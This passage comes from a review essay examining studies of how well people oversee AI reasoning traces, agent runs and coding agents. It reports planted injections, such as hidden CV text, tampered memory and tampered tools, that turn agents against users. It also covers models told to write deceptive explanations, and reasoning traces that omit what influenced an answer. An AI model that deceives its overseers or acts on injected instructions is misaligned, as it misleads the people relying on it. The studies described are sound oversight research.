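Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Park and colleagues argue that people trust reasoning when they like its conclusion, whatever its flaws, but a correlation can't establish that. Participants answered the question about errors first, so someone who found a contradiction may have agreed less and trusted less as a result, as a careful reader should. Average trust fell by a full point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or an invention, so people weren't ignoring the flaws. The participants who missed the flaw are more worrying, and they were the majority when the reasoning had missing steps.

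The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning with words such as "perhaps" or "without doubt". A confident tone left agreement and trust about the same, but it lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40%. If 40% of readers would otherwise report a flaw, about 29% would report it when the tone was confident. Some of this drop could come from readers being less willing to report errors in general, since a confident tone may also reduce false alarms about sound reasoning. Even so, the result suggests that studies that measure only trust can miss an effect of confident wording.

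People also miss flaws in explanations because they barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then, in a second stage, with an AI's suggestion. Some participants also got an explanation of which facts about the student had influenced the AI. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the second stage. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation as an attention check, and 87% of the people shown that explanation did not follow the instruction.

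The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the choice everyone had already made. People took about 46% less time when the AI agreed with them. This is a sensible way to save effort if disagreement is the main sign of trouble, but it means people can miss mistakes that they and the AI both make.

Participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, so anyone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have scored 73%. The increase is therefore not evidence that participants had learned from the explanations.

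### The layout of the reasoning

If people skim explanations and overlook gaps, a clearer layout might help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logical problems. One was a plain sequence of steps. Others gave a plan followed by its execution (Plan-and-Solve), a series of smaller problems (Least-to-Most), or a general template applied to the case (Buffer of Thoughts). The researchers planted one error in some of the reasoning traces and asked 50 people recruited in university classes to find it.

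| Format | Chose it as their favourite | False alarms on sound traces | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence of steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template applied to the case | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Answer with little or no working | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |

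The plan was the most popular format, but people with the plain steps were far better at finding the fault. People also misjudged which format helped them. More of them picked the series of smaller problems than any other format as the best for locating errors and for critical evaluation, but that format produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm figures are weak evidence. Two false alarms in 26 judgements would give 7.7%, and five in 24 would give 20.8%, so the best and worst formats could differ by only three people. The gap in finding the faulty step is much larger and less likely to be chance. That comparison is still uneven, because the researchers could plant errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats, the series of smaller problems and the template, which gave those two a different mix of errors. The model had also solved every problem correctly before the researchers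 tampered with its working, so the experiment tested proofreading rather than the ability to recognise a wrong answer.

Readers can manage a plain sequence of about four steps, as in these traces, but real traces can be much longer. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, cite a small reasoning model that averaged over 15,000 tokens, or pieces of words, on mathematical questions. They built a tool that uses a language model to divide a trace into phases, such as restating the problem, trying an approach and checking the result. The tool displays the phases as nested blocks or a timeline, and the reader can open each one to see the original text.

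In a test with 18 people, participants understood the model's strategy better and with less effort when they used either display than when they read the raw text. This is encouraging for people who read long traces, but readers who understand a strategy may still miss that it failed. The tool also relies on another language model to summarize the trace, and the summary could hide a missing step. Coding agents' traces pose a further difficulty because they mix reasoning with actions.

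### Faithfulness

Besides judging an answer, an overseer may want to know why the agent acted as it did, to predict how it will handle the next task. To help with this, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer.

Faithfulness is different from correctness, so an explanation can be unfaithful even when the answer is right. Suppose a coding agent finds a working fix in an old comment but says it deduced the fix from the error message. A developer who believes this explanation will expect the agent to do equally well on a file with no such comment.

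Hint experiments test whether a model's explanation mentions something that influenced its answer. Researchers add the influence themselves, because they have no readable record of the model's computation to compare with the explanation. They give the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. If the hint changes 50 answers and 15 of the reasoning traces mention it, the model has revealed the cause 30% of the time. Some answers change at random between attempts, so researchers also have to estimate how many switches would have happened without the hint.

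*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues, applied this test to models that produce reasoning traces. It found that the traces sometimes left out what had influenced the answer. Earlier work had found the same for step-by-step explanations by ordinary language models.

Hint experiments test for one kind of failure, in which a model's trace omits something that influenced its answer. A model can use a hint without working through the problem, so its trace may be more faithful on problems where it needs the intermediate steps. A trace that omits a hint may also be accurate in other respects. But hints reasonably resemble some influences that overseers worry about, such as an instruction in a file that the developer never saw. If the trace omits such an influence, reading it more carefully won't reveal it.

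Readers apparently cannot tell when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw one answer at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. Users of commercial products see even less of the reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show what appears to be a summary of the trace, which might leave out a hint that the trace mentioned.

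### Which steps mattered

A reasoning trace could mention everything that influenced an AI's answer and still mislead readers who misunderstand which parts mattered. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affected later ones.

The researchers took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3 had written for 15 simple arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence and had the model write the next sentence again, with the randomness in its choice of words switched off. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the removed sentence had influenced what the model wrote next. Another language model judged whether the meaning had changed, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

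They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. In each one, participants saw a marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference. On questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

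One of their examples shows why the task was so hard. A man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the question is how far he runs. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although another earlier sentence seems the obvious candidate because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the remark, the model's next sentence starts a plan instead of stating the distance.

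This shows that readers misjudge how a model uses its own text, not that they misunderstand the argument. The 60 metres also appeared in the original problem, so deleting the restatement removed no information. A reader who picked the restatement had correctly identified where the fact came from in the argument, though not what prompted the model to mention it just then. The test also concerns the next sentence, not the final answer, and the models had solved all of these problems correctly. Levy and colleagues recommend treating a trace as something to investigate rather than as a plain account of how the model works. A trace may therefore help a developer check the argument for a fix, even if she can learn little from it about why the agent wrote that fix.

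### Predicting what the model will do

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it helps people predict the model's behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations help in this way in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed people a yes/no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict the model's answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants predicted the answer first without an explanation and then with one. They were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought it would be wrong.

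The people in this experiment saw explanations by GPT-4, covering 50 questions with seven variations on each. The explanations improved their predictions. Their comments on how they made a prediction also indicated that they had used the explanations and not just guessed better the second time.

Hong and Roth ran a larger version in which language models made the predictions, using explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker predictor by about 30 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, since the stronger one was already more accurate without them. Explanations written after the answer helped as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. This is a little surprising if one expects reasoning to help because it comes from the process that produced the answer.

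Part of the 30-point gain may come from the predictors guessing more often. They could decline to answer, and the weaker one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions before it saw any explanations. A score below 50% suggests that refusals counted as errors. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by making the predictor refuse less often, which is the same problem as a shift in criterion. The size of the gain also depended heavily on how the researchers had varied the questions, so the exact figures would not carry over to another set.

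*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps predict a model's other answers. One model answers a question, such as whether a patient with certain test results has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first would answer for a similar patient. If the explanation makes these predictions more accurate, it must contain some information about how the first model decides. Explanations improved the predictions for every model the paper evaluated.

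The paper finds that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, which suggests that their explanations contain information that an outside observer does not have. The benefit therefore does not seem to come only from reading a sensible explanation of heart disease, whoever wrote it. This finding is the best evidence that self-explanations are more than plausible stories. However, a model made the predictions, and people may learn less from the same text.

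These results are compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can omit a hint and still describe accurately how the model weighs age against cholesterol. The prediction experiments measure how informative explanations are over a range of ordinary questions, while the hint experiments test for failures when researchers have planted a hidden influence. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the second. Average performance matters most for routine work, but it gives little assurance about rare hidden influences, such as an attacker's instruction.

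Predicting what a model will do is also a different skill from judging whether its answer is right. Suppose a model explains that a cheetah can outrun a car because cheetahs reach 300 kilometres an hour. Anyone can predict from this that the model will favour the cheetah over most sports cars too, but only a reader who knows that the speed is far too high can tell that the answer is wrong. Similarly, an agent might explain that it skips any test longer than a minute. The developer can then predict that it will skip the slow tests for the payment system, and she can run those herself.

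## Experiments on plans, action traces and summaries in agent interfaces

Most people in the experiments on explanations judged one answer with one piece of text beside it. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 61% of the time. An overseer who reads ten random steps from a 50-step run with one mistake has only a 20% chance of seeing it.

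Real agents correct some of their mistakes, which makes it harder to judge a run halfway through. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents working in browsers and desktop programs. They recorded 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. In one run, an agent typed the departure airport, "SEA", into the browser's address bar, then detected the mistake and went back. An overseer who stops an agent at the first visible mistake will often stop one that would have recovered, but always waiting for the agent to recover will often fail too, especially on the web tasks, where agents recovered from only 66 of 201 errors.

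An overseer has to choose when to check on an agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent, watched it run or reviewed the result afterwards. Each approach gives the overseer different cues. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong value that the agent later passes to a tool.

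In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven agents and sorted the interface design choices into 21 categories, such as how the interface presents the plan, previews the next step and describes each action. To check the list, they had 20 people book holiday homes or shop online with a researcher posing as an agent. The participants' comments required no new categories, so the list seems to cover what users care about. This test did not measure which displays help users catch mistakes.

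### Mistakes that people missed

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, through three small studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser and can run code. It first shows a plan that the user can edit, then a text trace of its steps with summaries, beside a live view of the browser and stored screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

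In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might when an agent works in the background. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Of the attempts that finished, one of nine was wrong for putting a pizza in an online cart, five of ten for finding every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and ten of twelve for answering a question about the Seattle Aquarium.

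The aquarium question was how much a family with two children would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. A guess that is $5 too low makes one child's tickets for the four visits $20 too cheap, which is hard to spot from the total. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

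In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote that the cart held three items, and the participant believed it, even though the browser was also available to check and showed only two.

Many participants looked mainly at the final result and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it doesn't work when the agent replaces a missing number with a plausible one. Most participants also found the trace long and repetitive. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

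It was not always clear what counted as a mistake. A participant who got five of the six tuna recipes thought that was probably good enough, and others changed their goals after seeing a partial result. The researchers adjusted their scoring when participants changed the task, and they accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had specified otherwise. The scoring was therefore lenient, and with so few people and tasks, the error counts are weak evidence of how often users in general miss errors.

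### Three ways to summarise a run

For the second study, the researchers designed three kinds of summary to replace the long trace as the first thing people look at:

- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows showing the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citations:** a short text that justifies the answer, with links to the screenshots behind each claim.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer has to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent made, such as that the family wants no guest tickets.

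Participants imagined returning to the result of a task they had set earlier. They decided whether the result was correct, or answered that they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. The full trace was always available. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Summary | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
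|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the specification on both right and wrong outputs, so it did not simply make them more suspicious. But its lead over the flowchart on wrong outputs was only six judgements, which could be chance. Each summary was also tested on different tasks, with only two wrong outputs each. If the flowchart was paired with the two subtler errors, the layout may have made no difference. Eight of the 12 participants had also been in the first study, so they had practice with the agent.

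People with the specification also spent about two minutes longer on each task and went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Several found the specification confusing because it separated the answer from the steps behind it. It may have helped partly because it left people unsatisfied and made them look further.

### Why a reasonable process misled people

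When participants accepted a wrong output, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct." Six of the 12 gave this kind of reason.

The aquarium task shows the flaw in this reasoning. A sensible plan is to look up the ticket and pass prices, multiply the ticket prices by four and subtract. The agent follows this plan whether it finds the youth price or makes one up, so a flowchart of the plan looks almost the same in both cases. In lens model terms, the overall process has low cue validity for errors in carrying out a step. A summary can make this worse by leaving out the detail that would have revealed the error.

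Seeing the agent's process does help people catch errors in its approach. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children. The same participant explained that an early mistake makes everything after it unreliable, which is hard to see when a summary reverses the order of the steps. Participants had good reasons for wanting to see the process, but some took a good approach as evidence that the agent had carried it out correctly.

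It is even harder to see what the agent failed to do. Participants wanted to know what it had searched for but not found, and which sources it had ignored. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers also had more trouble with missing steps than with false statements. The list of assumptions was meant to make such gaps visible, and several participants praised it. One preferred the specification because the other summaries conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any."

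The same problem affects interfaces that ask the user to approve a plan before the agent starts. Gaole He and others studied this arrangement in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that involving users in planning does not lead to appropriate trust. A user who has edited the plan has good reason to think it is sound, but she still doesn't know how well the agent will carry it out.

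*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise agents live on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors, for instance through misleading defaults. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised the agent. This was largely because they were cautious and often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. In signal detection terms, they may have applied a stricter criterion rather than discriminated better. A split screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions in the browser, which divided participants' attention. Some concentrated so hard on interpreting the agent that they stopped checking the website for manipulation.

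### Linking the summary to the trace

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot, and an icon showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown. Twelve new participants each judged eight outputs, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two interfaces, which they had not done in the second study.

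Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong output | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
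| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more wrong outputs with the new interface. They seem to have caught errors about 40 seconds faster, which the paper presents as the main benefit, but the margin of error includes zero, so there may have been no speedup.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong output were less confident than people who accepted a right one, and they could have used that doubt to decide which results to check again. With the new interface, people were just as confident about the wrong outputs they accepted as about the right ones. This result is fragile too, since it rests on 22 judgements and the margin of error for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero. It is still a reason not to judge an interface by how confident its users feel.

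Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements were misleading. The researchers added the ticks by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The checklist looked like an independent inspection but partly repeated the agent's self-report. Basing the ticks on the action log would be a different test, and researchers have begun to try out such links between claims and logs.

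Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 checked things like the arithmetic, and some of them missed an error elsewhere in the process. Correct multiplication is reassuring, but the result can still be wrong if the agent guessed one of the numbers.

Some features of the study may have hidden a real benefit. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which would reduce the difference between the interfaces. They probably also checked more carefully than they would at work, and several said so. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and some had helped build Magentic-UI, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures. It is unclear whether other agents' traces work better.

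### Pictures of a coding agent's run

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's run as a graph. Each node is an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Larger nodes show actions that took longer, and red nodes show actions that failed. The user can click a node to see the record behind it, or start a new branch from an earlier step without losing the work before it.

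The researchers first interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents and found that they distrusted summaries written by the agent and preferred evidence of what it had done. VibeTrace therefore builds its graph from recorded actions. In the experiment, 20 people answered ten multiple-choice questions about real runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the plain log of OpenCode, the coding agent that VibeTrace extends. They got 95% right with the graph, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, taking 100 seconds.

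Participants had different tasks in the two experiments, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the poor result for the flowchart. Yan and colleagues asked what had happened in a run, where an error was or what had caused it, so their participants already knew what to look for. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies had to decide whether there was an error at all. Yan and colleagues also wrote the questions for their own tool, and ten questions is a small sample of what a developer might need to know.

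Red nodes help most when the software can detect that an action failed. In one example, a user investigating two interface designs found three red nodes. The first marked a search tool that had temporarily refused requests, which did no harm because the later searches worked. The other two showed why the agent had never produced the web page he wanted. A guessed ticket price would not have produced a red node, because the software would have detected no failed action.

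### When the checks pass

Overseers can run their own tests instead of relying only on what the interface shows them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people do this. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short tasks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code only after it passed a set of automatic checks.

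In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault that the checks missed. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed it.

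The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| What the participant did about the silent fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but failed to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a relevant test | 26 |
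| Fixed it in another way | 2 |

In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could reveal the fault. They could still have found it by reading the code, but when participants relied on tests and failed, it was usually because they ran the wrong ones. They misread a useful result in only five cases.

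Asking the agent to check its own work has the same weakness. Some participants told it to handle unusual cases or write the tests, then ran whatever it gave them. This can work if the person understands what the tests cover. Otherwise, they are relying on the agent to think of cases it missed the first time.

Skill in Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault.

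After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent faults, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks revealed the fault. Some of the improvement may be practice, and the short tasks with planted faults encouraged people to look for traps, as one participant admitted doing. Participants' confidence hardly changed, even though they had just learned that it was a poor guide to whether their solutions worked.

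A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task with failing checks, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers call this result suggestive, because only six people were in the second situation and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the fault. If it holds up, people who oversee good agents would probably miss more silent faults, because they will nearly always have just seen a success.

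## Experiments in which the AI misleads the person overseeing it

A silent fault in an agent's code misleads the developer by accident. The developer is worse off if something has made the agent's account of its work convincing precisely when the work is bad. This can happen if an outsider has corrupted the agent, someone has instructed it to defend a false answer, or training has rewarded it for winning approval.

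An overseer can notice different things in each of these cases. A corrupted agent may report sincerely on what it did, because it works from information the attacker has changed. A model instructed to deceive has to argue for something false, and a careful reader can check its argument. Deception that arises from training is unintended, so nobody knows in advance what form it will take.

### Agents that an outsider has corrupted

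In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab to test whether people notice when an attacker turns their agent against them. The 303 participants each used an agent based on GPT-4o for three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report or answering email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the documents the agent read, its memory or its tools. One agent favoured a job candidate because of hidden text in that candidate's CV. Another overstated one taxi company's fares, which made a rival look cheaper.

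Participants later said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in each task, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant had received one of three kinds of warning: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. The table's counts are calculated from the paper's percentages, with three tasks per person.

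| Warning | All participants | Technical professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time disclaimer | 8.6% (47 of 549) | 6.8% (14 of 207) | 9.6% (33 of 342) |
| Persistent reminder | 20.0% (36 of 180) | 18.4% (16 of 87) | 21.5% (20 of 93) |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% (45 of 180) | 22.2% (14 of 63) | 26.5% (31 of 117) |

The paper presents the 8.6% as a share of people, but it is almost certainly a share of tasks. Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks, while several would give fractions of a person if they were shares of people. Li and colleagues also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something at least once.

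A bigger problem is that the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. It describes randomly assigning 303 people to the three warnings in groups of 101, 103 and 99, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60. Only the second set fits the reported percentages, since 103 people doing three tasks each would complete 309 tasks, and no whole number of those rounds to 20.0%. If everyone had an equal chance of seeing each warning, groups this uneven would almost never occur. The people who saw the alert may therefore have differed from the others, for instance by joining the study later. The gap between the disclaimer and the two stronger warnings is large, but its cause is less certain than it would be in a properly randomised experiment. The gap between the reminder and the alert is only nine tasks and could be chance.

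The experiment also had no untampered tasks, so d′ can't be calculated. Agents often produce slightly odd work without any attacker, and if people would have called 8% of honest outputs questionable, the disclaimer group could hardly tell tampered work from honest work. The alert may have raised the rate partly by making people more willing to say that something was wrong. Every task contained an attack, so the alert could never be a false alarm, which gave it an unrealistic advantage. Even so, people in the alert group reported nothing odd in three-quarters of their tasks.

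Describing the attack correctly is a stricter test, because a suspicious person can't pass it just by answering "yes". Li and colleagues report that 2.7% of users did this, but that figure appears to cover only the disclaimer group. In the alert group it was apparently 17.2%. The alert helped most when the output was easy to check. It raised the share of users who noticed the attack from 6% to 40% for cover letters, where the tampering left something visibly odd in the text, but only from 8% to 15% for travel prices. Only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so these percentages are rough.

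The questionnaire may have made participants look more observant than they were. Participants first answered whether they had noticed anything odd about the cover letters, then read that one letter contained manipulated content and rated how serious such a problem would be. Anyone who read this before answering about another task had a strong hint. The order of the questions also undermines the paper's claim that people recognise risky tasks but fail to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical attack the most serious and noticed it only 7.3% of the time, but if the medical questionnaire had the same order, they gave that rating after learning about the attack.

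### Who noticed the tampering

Technical professionals noticed less than other participants, whichever warning they were given. The gap was widest in a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package. None of the professionals in the disclaimer group noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of the output and forget to ask how the agent produced it.

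The numbers are too small to establish a paradox. Across all the tasks, professionals noticed something in 44 of 357 cases (12%) and others in 84 of 552 (15%), a gap that could easily be chance. The result for the software package would be consistent with none of 22 professionals and three of 37 others noticing something. The two groups may also have done different tasks, because the researchers reserved one block for people with relevant backgrounds.

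Nothing suggests that technical skill protected anyone. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, better programmers fixed more silent faults. Programming skill helps when the fault is in code that a person can run, but it is less useful when an attacker has altered a document that only the agent reads.

People who noticed something had started with slightly less trust in AI than the rest (an average of 3.68 versus 3.96 on a five-point scale) and were more likely to have seen an AI system fail before. This fits the idea that sceptics look more closely, but another analysis in the same paper found that people with low and high initial trust noticed about equally often (8.2% and 8.3%). Those rates are too low to cover all three groups, so the two analyses may have used different participants. Participants who said they often double-check AI output did no better than those who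 said they check less often.

Trust during the task was much more strongly linked to noticing. People who put little trust in the agent's output noticed something in 23% of tasks, compared with 7% for the others. But participants reported this trust after finishing, so noticing a problem may have lowered it.

Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI more afterward, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One technical professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety." In the terms of Liao and Sundar's MATCH model, people treated the warning as a cue that the system was well designed. An overseer who reads a warning this way may relax when it is meant to make her look more closely.

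### Explanations written to deceive

In HAT-Lab, the attacker changed the information the agent had. Other researchers have told a model to argue for something false without changing its information. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people in the United States to rate true and false news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After rating each headline, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. In half of the design, the verdict appeared alone, such as "This is false." In the other half, it came with an explanation, which the researchers had generated by having GPT-3, a much older model, complete "This is true because" or "This is false because", depending on the condition.

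A wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation moved beliefs a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the same directions, increasing each effect by a little over 40%.

The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations change people's minds more often than honest ones. Participants did revise their ratings further after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. But this doesn't prove that the deceptive explanations were more persuasive, because people who already lean towards the truth can revise their ratings further away from it than towards it. If a reader rates a true headline 4, an honest explanation can raise her rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. The researchers also hadn't preregistered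 this comparison. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports the same ordering from 1,192 people, but it appears to be an earlier and broader account of the same project rather than an independent replication.

Participants were less convinced when the reasons, true or not, didn't support the verdict. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic could protect them, which is plausible for explanations with this flaw. It would not help with a valid argument from a false premise. For example, "Nothing calls this function, so it is safe to delete" is logical, and the developer will discover that the premise is false only if she searches the code for calls.

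Other personal qualities offered little protection. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly less affected. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by false verdicts given without an explanation, but their trust did not change how much more an explanation misled them. People who were confident in their own knowledge were sometimes influenced more, according to MIT Media Lab's summary of the experiment, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025).

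### What makes a false explanation convincing

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) varied the style of the explanations given for an AI's answers. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 exam questions, with an AI's answer and an explanation by Meta's Llama 3.3 for each question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they had based the rating on.

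Fan and colleagues report "nearly identical trust" in right answers (average 4.59) and wrong ones (4.53). These averages cover only the ratings that people said they had based on the explanation, about 65% of the total. The comparison is misleading because participants who recognised a wrong answer would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, which would exclude their ratings. Among ratings that people based on their own knowledge, right answers averaged 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. Across all ratings, right answers averaged about 0.37 points higher, so people could tell the difference, but not very well.

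How well they could tell it depended heavily on the question.

| Questions | Average trust in right answers | Average trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard | about 4.5 | 4.73 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |
| Social sciences and law | 5.04 | 3.92 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |

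People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones when the questions were easy, and in subjects where they could follow the argument or already knew the facts. On hard questions and in medicine and business, they trusted wrong answers slightly more. This reversal may come from the particular questions, or it may occur because a model can tailor invented evidence to fit its answer, while the real evidence for a correct answer is often messier. Either way, this is a practical problem for overseers, because people are most likely to delegate the questions they can't judge.

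The most convincing false explanations sounded as if an expert had written them. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually earned more trust than flattery or sympathy. The paper also ranks 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, but each received only about 65 ratings, so the exact order means little. The broader result for citations rests on much more data. Citations are easy to fake, because a model can write one without having looked anything up.

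Participants with high initial trust in AI gave wrong answers an average rating of 4.61, the highest of any group, and Fan and colleagues list them among the most vulnerable. But they rated right answers 5.78, and this gap of 1.17 points was also the largest of any group. In signal detection terms, they had a laxer criterion but seem to have discriminated better. Participants aged 18 to 24 hardly discriminated at all, with a gap of only 0.14 points.

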